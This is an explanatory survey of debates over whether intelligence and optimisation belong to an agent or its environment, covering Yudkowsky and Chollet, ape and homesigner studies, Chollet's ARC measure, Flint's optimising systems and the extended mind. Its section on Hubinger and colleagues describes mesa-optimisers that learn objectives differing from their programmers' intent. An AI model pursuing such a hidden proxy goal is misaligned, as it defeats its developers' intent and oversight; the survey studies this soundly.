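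On the point about wild children, Yudkowsky replied that the visual part of the brain also fails to develop properly without light, yet nobody thinks light contains the instructions for building it. Evolution can rely on any input that is always present, so a child's need for company doesn't show how much of an adult's ability comes from culture. He also argued that exceptional people are a poor guide to what is possible, because human brains are so alike. Einstein's wasn't 100 times larger than anyone else's, or 10,000 times faster. The limits of the cleverest chimpanzee wouldn't have shown that humans could never reach the Moon.

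Yudkowsky's main example was the board game Go. Human masters learn from a vast store of past games and from other masters. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, started with neither and played at a far superhuman level after three days of games against itself. To show that more brains don't automatically produce more ability, Yudkowsky also pointed to a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online.

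AlphaGo Zero did without human culture, but it still had an environment. That environment was unusually convenient because a computer can play Go and score the result without interacting with the outside world. A program that tried to learn medicine in the same way would need patients or a very good simulation of them. Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of objection and asked why anyone should assume a sharp distinction between Go and general problem-solving. But even without a sharp distinction, slow feedback could make a machine improve much more slowly.

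### Bottlenecks

Finally, Chollet argued from history that self-improving systems are common but don't improve explosively. Good robots make better robots, and investors reinvest their profits, but as one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, so progress tends to be linear or to level off. He compared self-improving AI most closely to science, and judged that physics had advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

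Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially, and that some feedback loops are much faster than others, as a nuclear weapon shows. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but blamed its slow progress on human bureaucracies and the need to teach every new person from scratch. He expected neither to hold back a machine working alone.

The economic evidence refutes Chollet's statement that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. But it comes from civilisation improving itself, with all its people and tools, so it is weak evidence about whether a machine could do so alone. Yudkowsky's concession about slow progress in science matters more than he allowed, since his explanation for the slowness is a conjecture.

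One of his examples shows what the two men would have to measure. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes up a fraction $s$ of the researchers' time, and thinking takes up the rest. Then

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/1000}$$

If $s$ is 20%, progress is only about 5 times faster. To get near 50 times, $s$ has to be about 2%. Yudkowsky was optimistic because he thought the faster researchers could lower $s$ by switching to smaller experiments that finished sooner. He expected clever agents to avoid most bottlenecks in this way, while Chollet expected new bottlenecks to replace them.

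### Two brains in one household

The effect of a better brain is easier to see if the environment stays the same. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in Gua, a chimpanzee aged seven and a half months, and raised her alongside their ten-month-old son Donald. According to *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity*, the Kelloggs bathed, dressed, fed and talked to both infants in the same way. They wanted to know whether a chimpanzee behaves like a chimpanzee because of its genes or because other chimpanzees raise it.

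Gua learned some things faster than Donald. But in the nine months of the experiment she never imitated human speech, whereas Donald imitated her food bark. This looks like good evidence for Yudkowsky's view. He had said that a chimpanzee is also one piece in a larger system, and that humans are still much smarter.

But Gua and Donald differed in body as well as brain. According to *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees*, chimpanzees can't speak partly because of their anatomy. Later researchers taught sign language to Washoe and other chimpanzees, who used it in two-way exchanges. Part of the gap that the Kelloggs observed therefore came from the body, as Chollet might have predicted.

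Upbringing accounts for some of the gap in other experiments too. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, examined nine studies that reported better social understanding in children than in apes. In every one, researchers tested the apes in cages and the children outside them, and nearly all the apes had grown up in institutions. In one of the studies, children were better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object, but the two apes raised by people did about as well as the children.

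In another study, about half of the children pointed at toys less than 2 metres away without moving closer, while none of the apes gestured towards food 6 metres away before approaching it. When Leavens and colleagues showed 166 chimpanzees food at roughly the children's distance, about half communicated from where they were. These results weaken many claims about gestures. But no upbringing has yet produced a chimpanzee that can design an aircraft, so they don't come close to explaining the whole difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence.

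### Similar brains in different company

Kellogg thought that the reverse experiment, raising a normal child outside civilisation, would be unethical and illegal. The wild children Chollet cites are weak evidence, because nobody tested them before they were lost or abandoned. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) found a much better comparison in Nicaragua. They studied four *homesigners*, deaf adults who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with their own gestures. They compared them with six deaf users of Nicaraguan Sign Language and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

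When an experimenter held up a card with a cat on one side and a cap on the other, everyone could identify which picture the experimenter saw. The homesigners also did as well as the others at working out how an object looked from another angle and remembering what a photograph showed after the scene had changed. But they did worse on *false belief* tasks, which test whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. Some people in the comparison groups failed these tasks too. A lack of schooling can't easily explain the difference, because the hearing group had about as little schooling.

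Four people are too few to establish the size of the effect, but studies of deaf children with delayed language have similar results. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes delays in these children's understanding of false belief, even on tasks designed to need as few words as possible.

The signers in the comparison group had no existing sign language to learn either. They were among the deaf children who came together at a school in Managua from the late 1970s and created one by communicating with each other. The homesigners' relatives gestured to them but didn't use the gestures among themselves. So people could build the missing part of their environment, as Yudkowsky would expect of capable agents. But they needed one another to do it, which fits Chollet's picture better.

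An internalist can reply that language gave the signers better brains, much as learning the streets changed the brains of London's taxi drivers. The comparison therefore supports the dependence claim without establishing the bearer claim. It is also compatible with Gua's case, since a human home doesn't turn a chimpanzee into a person even though a human brain needs a shared language to develop everything that other people's brains do. Neither result shows how much a machine with a better brain could achieve in a world that already has libraries and laboratories, or how quickly it could build better ones.

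### Intelligence as efficiency

Two years after the exchange, Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposed a definition that seems to put intelligence back in the agent. It defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a chosen scope of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Skill alone isn't enough to show intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

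In his model, an intelligent system trains on a task and produces a *skill program*, which then takes the test without any further help. The system's score is

$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T\in\text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_C p_C\,\frac{G}{P+E}\right]$$

- $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value someone places on solving it.
- $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability.
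- $G$ is the difficulty of generalising. It is the share of the shortest good solution that neither the system's starting state nor the simplest program that did best in training supplies.
- $P$ stands for *priors*, the share of the solution already contained in the system at the start.
- $E$ is experience, the relevant new information the system receives during training, on the same scale.

Suppose two systems always solve a task with $G=0.6$, both start with $P=0.1$, and the values outside the fraction equal 1. The system that needs 0.2 of experience scores $0.6/0.3=2$, while the one that needs 0.5 scores $0.6/0.6=1$. A program whose makers wrote in the whole solution, like Legg and Hutter's table of ready-made answers, has $G=0$, so it scores 0 however well it performs.

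Chollet says explicitly that the system that writes the skill program is what is intelligent, and that the program itself is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it. On the bearer claim, he now sounds like an internalist, and a stricter one than many, because he excludes even the part of the agent that does the task.

But Chollet also accepts the relativity claim, because someone has to choose the scope and the values $\omega_T$, and he calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". He rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents and recommends measuring machines against human tasks. He argues that people are specialists too. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route. A better course of training can also bring out more of a system's intelligence.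 The definition is consistent with his 2017 essay if intelligence is a property of the learner but its measure depends on the learner's world.

The formula also doesn't settle where the learner ends, so one could treat a person with a notebook, or a whole laboratory, as the system. The line between knowledge and intelligence is uncertain too. Chollet wants to correct for what a system knows at the start, but not for its built-in ways of learning, which he says *are* intelligence. He admits that the brain's navigation machinery could count as either. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the intuitive idea of intelligence reduces entirely to it.

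Chollet built a test on these principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). AI companies now use its successors, the ARC-AGI tests. Each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only knowledge that people are thought to have from birth or soon after, for example that objects persist and that small collections can be counted. Chollet kept 200 of the 600 evaluation tasks private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

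The definition doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because it measures learning efficiency by information, not time, though Chollet mentions speed and energy as possible additions. A machine could learn inefficiently by this standard and still overtake everyone if it ran fast enough. Yudkowsky had already said in 2017 that people could call such a gap in capability whatever they liked if they didn't want to call it an intelligence gap.

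### Self-improvement in late 2026

The evidence on Chollet's forecast of slow improvement is now mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, which is roughly consistent with Chollet's bottlenecks. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The AI Futures Project also sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding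 up one lab's research (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so people and their tools are still part of the loop. Chollet expected such a loop but thought it would progress at a roughly linear pace, and the November statements are evidence against that pace.

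## Whether optimisation is in the optimiser, 2008 to 2022

Nine years before his exchange with Chollet, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation. By optimisation he meant steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. If he was right, whether intelligence is in the agent depends partly on whether optimisation is in the agent. Yudkowsky identified optimisation by its results. Later researchers identified it by the machinery that produces the results, or by the behaviour of a whole physical system, and their definitions differ even on whether a ball rolling downhill counts as optimisation.

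### Improbable outcomes

A Toyota Corolla contains roughly $10^{29}$ atoms, and nearly every other way of arranging them would produce something that isn't a car, let alone one as good. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, used this example to introduce a measure. An observer ranks the possible outcomes in the order that the optimising process prefers, picks out all those at least as good as the actual outcome, and works out how likely one of them would be by default. The measure is

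$$\text{bits}=\log_2\frac{1}{P(\text{outcome at least as good, by default})}$$

Each extra bit halves the default probability, so hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

The observer usually has to guess what the process prefers. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, which came out a month later, Yudkowsky recommended guessing from some of the evidence and testing the guess on the rest. Attributing preferences to a system is worthwhile only if it makes the system easier to predict. Someone who plays chess against Deep Blue can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. There is no reason to attribute preferences to a coin that always lands heads, because knowing that it always lands heads is enough to predict every flip.

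The score also depends on the surroundings, though this isn't obvious from the formula. Suppose a lamp lights only when ten switches are all up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The default chance of light is 1 in 1,024, so a visitor who pushes all ten switches up has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. In the next room, an electrician has bypassed eight of the switches, so the lamp lights whenever the other two are up, which happens by chance one time in four. The visitor makes the same ten pushes there and gets the same light, but scores only 2 bits. The visitor is the same in both rooms, and the 8-bit difference comes from the wiring.

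Choosing the default also requires deciding whether it includes other people's actions. Suppose a caretaker puts all the switches up every evening. If the default includes the caretaker, the lamp would have come on anyway, so the visitor scores 0 bits. But Yudkowsky's default is what would happen without optimisation, which seems to exclude the caretaker too. The visitor then scores 10 bits, even though the lamp would have come on without the visitor.

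Yudkowsky's readers immediately raised similar difficulties. One wrote that a workshop, a junkyard and the internet might be enough to build a motor vehicle, whereas a desert island might yield a wooden bicycle at best. The same reader imagined two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy nearby to get itself out. They are equally powerful only if the energy counts as part of the computer. Yudkowsky replied to the first example that this was why he spoke of "optimization processes" and not just of optimisers, since it takes an economy and a history of science to produce a nuclear power plant. His reply is fair, but it is also consistent with the interactionist view.

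Another reader objected that, on this definition, amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it would make him less *powerful*. He described intelligence as power divided by the resources used, such as time, computing, senses and limbs, so a man who still achieved his goals without limbs would have to be very intelligent.

Dividing by resources works better in some cases than others. Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* described a village idiot who learns the password to an abandoned bank account and can then do far more than Einstein. Counting the money as a resource would lower the idiot's score, but someone would have to decide which parts of the surroundings are resources and what each is worth. Another commenter described a brilliant AI on a computer that has sensors but no way to affect anything outside itself. It achieves nothing, so its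 score is zero however little computing time it uses. To give it credit, one has to specify what it could be connected to and ask what it would do then.

Legg, whose own measure of intelligence had come out the year before, objected instead that a tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find if the whole space slopes towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if nothing indicates where it is. One commenter gave the example of writing 10 million identical bits. Only two of the $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Writing 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song is much harder but scores less, because many more strings qualify.

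Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people can see the rule. A mind that could only submit whole strings and hear "right" or "wrong" would find it harder than the second. That is true, but it means the number of bits doesn't measure how much of the work the agent had to do, since a slope towards the goal helps a searcher much as arrows help in a maze.

In his answer to Legg, Yudkowsky also wrote that an optimising process "squeezes the future into a particular region" from many different starting points. The formula leaves out this variety, since it can score a single outcome. Twelve years later, the idea became central to another definition.

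### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser without reference to outcomes. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser is therefore "a property of its internal structure", and not of its behaviour. On this definition, the visitor to the two lamps is an optimiser in both rooms if they consider various settings and pick one that should give light, but not in either room if they copy the settings from a note on the wall.

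Their example of something that isn't an optimiser is a bottle cap, taken from the AI researcher Daniel Filan. A cap keeps water in a bottle when the water could otherwise be in many other places, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Its designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water. Similarly, training optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier itself generally doesn't optimise anything.

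Hubinger and colleagues wanted a definition of this kind because they were worried about what training might produce. A learning algorithm searches for a network that performs well, and the network it finds might itself search. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective is whichever one the training process happened to find, which may differ from the programmers' objective. Suppose an agent learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which by watching it in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other objects painted red, an agent looking for red things would go to those objects instead of the doors.

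This is a good argument for looking inside the agents. The two already differ in those first mazes, even though their results there are identical, and changing the environment only reveals the difference.

The environment has another role in the paper, as a cause of optimisers. A trained system can act well because training has tuned its habits, or because it searches for a good action when it needs one. Suppose that training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, that the environment contains $N$ situations which each need a completely different policy, and that producing a system capable of $x$ bits of search costs $f(x)$ bits. Training has to spread what is left of its budget over all $N$ situations, whereas the system can put its own search entirely into the situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

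$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose, with invented values, that $P=100$ and $f(x)=x^2$. With two situations, the best choice is $x=1$, and each situation gets 50.5 bits, nearly all from training. With 20 situations, the best choice is $x=10$, which uses the whole budget. Each situation gets 10 bits, all from the system's own search, compared with 5 if the system used habits alone.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but it suggests why a world with fixed signposts would produce reflex agents, while a changing one would produce planners. They draw the same contrast between plants, whose simple policies evolution has fixed in advance, and animals with nervous systems. An internalist can agree that varied environments favour agents that search and still say that the search happens inside the agent.

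Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged, however, that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that people understood too little about the insides of neural networks to check whether a given one qualified. In a footnote they added that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, the property that worried them. Their definition also leaves out success, so a planner with a hopelessly wrong map is an optimiser, while a reflex agent that always reaches the exit is not. Judging how good a planner is therefore requires considering its environment as well.

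### A system without an engine

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) dropped the assumption that some particular thing has to do the optimising. He defined an *optimising system* as a physical system that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, the *basin of attraction*, to a smaller set, the *target set*, even when something disturbs it along the way. The system includes everything involved, so when people build a house, it consists of the people, the bricks and the site. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

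His first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It keeps an estimate $x$ and repeatedly reduces the error $(x^2-2)^2$ by moving $x$ a little way down the slope, which is $4x(x^2-2)$. At $x=1$ the slope is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the estimate rises to 1.004. If someone interrupts the program and overwrites the estimate with 3, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program heads back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a central variable while they were running.

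Flint took the basin to be every number that the computer can store, but it is smaller than that. If the program starts at 0, the slope is zero and it stops there. From −1 it goes to −1.414, and from 100 it overshoots by more at every step. These failures fit his general point that every basin has an edge, and he says that an optimising system "dies" when something pushes it past that edge.

A ball in a valley is also an optimising system, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone nudges it on the way. A wall across the slope would stop it, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Adding the robot makes the system more robust, since it can now withstand disturbances that gravity alone could not overcome, but it also makes the system fragile in a new way, because changing one bit in the robot's memory might disable the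 robot.

A tree growing in a sealed plot of soil moves towards a set of configurations in which it is fully grown, even if it loses leaves or branches or someone cuts it off at the base. Flint could not divide the plot into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Natural selection explains why the tree exists, but it isn't part of the plot. The tree's DNA is in the plot, but it can do nothing without the cells that read it and the roots and leaves that supply those cells.

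Flint describes such differences with two measures besides robustness. *Duality* is how far one can separate an engine of optimisation from the object it optimises. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change to the system can give it a new target and still leave it an optimising system.

| System | Disturbances it withstands | Separate engine | Change needed for a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
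| Ball in a valley | Nudges to the ball | None obvious | Reshaping the valley |
| Ball, valley and robot | Nudges and barriers | The robot | A few bits of the robot's memory |
| Tree in soil | Lost leaves, a felled trunk | None | New DNA in every cell |

Where duality is low, Flint thinks that asking which part is the optimiser has no answer. Filan had asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, since the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint compared this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. In his view, a person at work in an economy is an optimising system for money, and the liver is a necessary part of that system.

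The definition classifies both the caretaker and the bottle cap correctly. The caretaker and the switches are an optimising system because the lamp comes back on each evening, no matter who used the switches during the day. This classification doesn't require working out what would have happened in a world without optimisers. A capped bottle of water is not an optimising system, because water inside it stays there but drops placed outside don't go back in, so the basin is no larger than the target set.

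This is the bearer claim applied to optimisation, since it treats the whole system as the thing that optimises. But Flint reached it by choosing a definition that includes a rolling ball, so a system would have to meet much stricter conditions before anyone called it intelligent. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail's wiki, accepts that anything with a basin of attraction optimises, but reserves the more interesting kind of optimisation for agents. It also reports that no formal definition of an optimising system is generally accepted.

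Flint's definition also still depends on the observer's choices. Flint says that a satellite isn't an optimising system, because it doesn't return to its orbit after a push. A reader replied that it is one if the target is burnt wreckage on the Earth's surface, since drag slowly brings satellites down from many different orbits. Another pointed out that one can make the basin as large as one likes by adding irrelevant variables to the description and assuming that the system always resets them to zero. A third argued that measuring robustness already requires knowing which part does the optimising. Switching off a powerful AI is a tiny physical change with an enormous effect, and it is hard to say why that change should count as large without mentioning what the AI does. This reader preferred to define optimisation as a kind of computation, namely planning towards a goal, which is close to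 the definition used by Hubinger and colleagues.

Duality partly supports the internalist view. Flint agrees that a robot moving a vase is a clear case of an engine and its object, and he said in discussion that most AI systems of the time were similarly dualistic, because they ran on computers that the outside world mostly did not interfere with. A few bits in the robot's memory determine where the vase will end up. So "the optimiser" might be a good description of the machines that matter most to this debate, even if it fails for trees. Flint had also suggested that an engine is typically easy to break. A reader replied that a well-made AI would survive the loss of a server and still be the engine, and Flint agreed that this makes duality a poor test for whether a system contains an AI.

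### Putting the object back

Adding a robot to the valley makes the system more robust, so the robot must contribute something. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested a way to describe the contribution in a comment on Flint's essay:

- A *task* is an environment together with a target set.
- An object *solves* a task if adding it to the environment makes the whole into an optimising system for that target set.
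- The object's *performance* on the task is how fast the system reaches the target and how much disturbance it withstands.
- The *generality* of the object's intelligence depends on how many tasks it solves, how varied they are, and how well it performs on them.

Not every ball reaches the bottom of a valley with a wall across it, but every ball does when the robot is there, so the robot solves that task. It may fail in a valley full of water, so whether it solves a task depends on both the robot and the valley. Generality combines an object's results across a list of tasks. Once the list is fixed, only a change in the object can alter the combined result, so generality is again a property of the object, as solubility is a property of salt. Shah's proposal therefore starts from a definition with no separate agent and arrives at something close to universal intelligence. The relativity claim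 also applies to it, because an object that solves many indoor tasks and one that solves many outdoor tasks can swap ranks when the list changes.

Crediting the object is awkward because the definition is biased towards whatever is added last. Shah noticed that an accounting program would count as solving the task of keeping correct accounts, since adding it to an office that already has an accountant produces a system that keeps them. The same reasoning applies to Filan's liver. Adding a liver to a person who lacks one produces a system that makes money, so under a strict reading of the definition the liver has solved the task of making money, along with almost every other task a person can do.

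Shah suggested fixing this by requiring that the system also withstand changes in the behaviour of any human in the environment. That rules out the accounting program, which achieves nothing if the accountant goes home, and the liver, since a patient who decides to stay in bed earns no money. But it works by naming in advance a part of the environment that isn't allowed to do the optimising. A liver transplanted into an ape that is good at finding fruit would still count as a fruit-finder.

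Flint liked the proposal but saw another complication, which is that an object needs information about its target. A robot that moves a vase to one spot differs from a robot that moves it to another, if only in the coordinates stored in its memory, so strictly speaking a different object solves each task. He suggested using a function that takes a goal and returns an object with that goal built in. Shah had imagined that each task would come with a description of its target, but he thought Flint's version would also work and would cover objects that could do something but don't want to. He gave himself as an example, since he could lock puppies in cages but wouldn't.

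In Flint's version, general intelligence belongs to the robot with its goal left blank. This is almost the optimising kernel, but it also includes the robot's arms.

### Worlds the agent doesn't know

In a review of Flint's essay, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that his definition leaves out learning, which she considered the most important thing about agents. She described agency as optimisation plus learning: an agent can steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. She also wrote that the definition isn't especially new, because mathematicians who study dynamical systems already call a target set with a basin an *attractor*.

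Two simple robots show the difference. Suppose the lowest point of a valley is to the left of the ball. One robot always pushes the ball left, while the other looks for the lowest point and pushes the ball towards it. Each robot belongs to an optimising system with the same target in this valley, but only the second does in a mirror-image valley. Someone who studied only the first valley, without changing its shape, could not use Flint's definition to tell the robots apart.

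Kosoy thought that this matters in practice. Bacteria tend towards infecting more hosts, and runaway global warming tends towards higher temperatures, so if optimisation makes AI dangerous, pandemics and climate change belong to the same category of risk. These risks call for very different solutions, and she thought that learning sets AI apart. Flint's classification includes systems that optimise without being agents, and his example was a tree. Kosoy complained that he gave no example of an AI system of this kind.

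One could try to fit learning into Flint's framework by counting a change in the valley's shape as a disturbance. The robot that looks would then belong to the more robust system, since its ball reaches the bottom even after someone swaps the valley for its mirror image. This seems a reasonable extension, but the list of permitted disturbances would then serve the same purpose as Legg and Hutter's set of environments, and someone would have to choose the list and decide how much each disturbance counts.

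Flint had already conceded part of the point when a reader asked whether a black hole at the centre of a galaxy would make the galaxy an optimising system. He said yes, and added that his definition therefore wasn't yet a very good definition of agency. He pointed to Shah's proposal as a way forward.

Kosoy's objection moves the debate back towards the agent, because the second robot differs from the first in something internal that it carries from valley to valley. But the environment still matters, because a robot has to be tested in a range of worlds to show that it can learn, and no robot could learn in a world whose slopes changed at random from moment to moment.

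### Solutions in one step

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that Flint's definition requires gradual improvement over time, which some methods of optimisation don't involve. To find where $x^2-6x+10$ is lowest, a program can work out that the slope is $2x-6$, set it to zero and solve for $x=3$. It never makes a guess and improves it, so no path leads from a basin to a target. If someone changes the 6 to an 8 halfway through, the program doesn't recover from the disturbance and answers 4 instead of 3.

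Flint replied that one-step methods are rarer than they look. Software often solves systems of linear equations by repeated approximation, because the direct method is unstable. Even the quadratic formula contains a square root, which computers typically calculate step by step. But he admitted that some one-step methods exist, that people normally call them optimisation, and that his definition excludes them. He was interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target despite interference, which he thought were central to AI and agency. He used the term "optimizing system" because it was the closest name he could find for them.

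Wentworth wasn't satisfied, because he thought the repeated approximation usually solves only a small part of a problem, and the method as a whole may still work in one step. An AI might similarly split a hard problem into pieces and gradually improve its answer to each, without ever improving an answer to the whole. He also noted that the usual statement of an optimisation problem, "find the $x$ that makes $f(x)$ largest", doesn't mention time.

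The exchange is partly about the meaning of a word, and Flint's answer is fair but incomplete. The one-step solver also shows how much the definitions differ. Yudkowsky's formula gives it as many bits as a gradual method that reaches the same answer. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition it is a doubtful case, because it has an explicit objective but goes straight to the solution without comparing alternatives. The solver also helps the internalist's case, because everything that makes it find the right answer, apart from the problem itself, seems to be in the program. For Flint, however, it doesn't optimise at all unless it is part of a larger system that checks the answer and tries again.

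In 2022 Wentworth proposed that agents optimise things far away from themselves, meaning that many steps of cause and effect lie in between. Someone who plans a party acts now to influence an evening weeks later. A rock, at most, "optimises" its own behaviour. Most of the planner's interactions with the surroundings, such as air molecules bouncing off the planner's hair, make no difference to the party. Only a small summary of the planner's actions lasts long enough to affect it.

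Wentworth argued that, within limits, this summary stays much the same wherever one draws the agent's boundary. A driver often identifies with the car, and when the goal is to reach another city, it hardly matters whether the agent ends at the driver's skin or the car's bumper. If he is right, the textbook's uncertainty about where an agent stops matters less than it seemed to, because many different boundaries pick out the same agent. That would help the internalist say what the agent is, though the agent might then include the car. Wentworth hadn't yet shown that some systems optimise at a distance and others don't, and without that result the idea can't distinguish a planner from a rock.

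### What a system is trying to do

Many people would deny that a tree optimises anything, because it doesn't intend to grow tall. Flint mentions this objection but sets it aside. He thinks people look for a central mind with intentions because they believe they have one. He also thinks that most optimising systems contain no such mind, and that human minds are less centralised than they seem.

Intentions are harder to set aside for machines than for trees. Shah tried to restate some standard problems of AI safety in Flint's terms and had trouble with two of them. He found it hard to formalise *outer alignment*, which means that the training objective matches what the programmers want, but this only made him think the concept less important. He also found it hard to formalise *intent alignment*, which means that an AI is trying to do what its user wants, whether or not it succeeds. Flint's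 framework describes only where systems end up, and Shah could find no way to express "trying" in it. He counted this against the framework, although he welcomed most of its other consequences.

In the red-door mazes, the agent that looks for doors and the agent that looks for red things belong to optimising systems with the same target. Flint's framework can separate them if someone paints the doors blue, since that is a disturbance like any other. But this only distinguishes their end points, and doesn't show what either agent was after before the change. For Hubinger and colleagues, each agent was after whatever objective its search was using. That answer works only if the agent runs a search and someone can find the objective.

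Flint agreed with Shah that an outside view of this kind makes it very difficult to say much about intentions. He suggested that an AI might count as intent-aligned if it would reach the user's goal in a large set of benign environments, even if unlikely mistakes or unusual conditions could make it fail elsewhere. But he admitted that this didn't capture the spirit of intent alignment, which he took to be about looking inside the AI and understanding its goals.

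## Whether the surroundings are part of what is intelligent, 1998 to 2022

Flint's definition treats a whole physical system as the thing that optimises. In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had already made a similar argument about thinking, that part of a person's mind can be outside the head.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with three people who have to judge whether a shape on a screen will fit into a slot, as in Tetris. One rotates the shape in imagination. Another can also press a button that rotates it on the screen, which is faster. The third, in the future, has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work seems to be part of that person's thinking, and the button does the same job. The only obvious difference is that the button is outside the skull, which can't settle the matter because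 the dispute is about whether thinking stops at the skull.

This reasoning relies on what philosophers now call the *parity principle*: if part of the world does something we would readily count as thinking if it happened in a head, then that part of the world is part of the person's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers's main example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook, in which he writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the address was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

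Clark and Chalmers argue against saying that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because an explanation of almost anything he does would then need an extra step about the notebook. They think this step would be as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so two people with the same insides can have different beliefs and act differently.

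A notebook must meet certain conditions to count as part of its owner's mind. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry as true when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that this last condition is necessary. The internet would usually fail these conditions, but a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might meet them. Clark and Chalmers answer the objection that someone could steal the notebook by noting that a surgeon or too much drink could also interfere with Inga's memory.

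The argument is about beliefs and thinking, so it doesn't directly establish anything about intelligence. It also supports the bearer claim less than it seems to. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself is best regarded as an organism coupled with outside resources. If so, the notebook is inside the agent, and an internalist could accept this by widening the agent's boundary and still looking for intelligence inside it. Clark and Chalmers also concede that the brain, perhaps together with the body, is a portable package of abilities worth studying in its own right.

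### The pencil and the mathematician

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010), Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, the mistake of inferring that something is part of a person's thinking because it is closely connected to the person. They make the accusation with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle, but they aren't part of it.

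Their best example is older, and Aizawa repeated it in a blog post, *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010). The kidney filters impurities from the blood. The heart's pumping and the width and valves of the blood vessels all affect the filtering, but it happens in the kidney, not throughout the circulatory system. The same objection applies to Beer's coupled equations. They can show that an agent and its environment jointly produce behaviour, but not that the environment does any of the thinking.

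Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who wrote with Aizawa) and Chauncey Maher give the clearest reply in *Cognitive Spread*. They point out that the argument was that Otto's body and the notebook together make up a third thing, a larger system that does the remembering. Nobody had argued that the notebook is part of Otto's brain. The argument also requires the notebook to do the job that a memory would do, not just to be closely connected to Otto.

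Adams and Maher illustrate the difference with a game of chess. The pieces are part of the game, while the pizza the players eat only gives them the energy to move the pieces. The pencil in the joke is more like the pizza, since a mathematician who writes "2 + 2 = 4" already knows the answer. But the joke relies on an unusually weak case, because someone who multiplies 49,885,320 by 12,534,959 on paper uses the positions of the digits to work out the answer.

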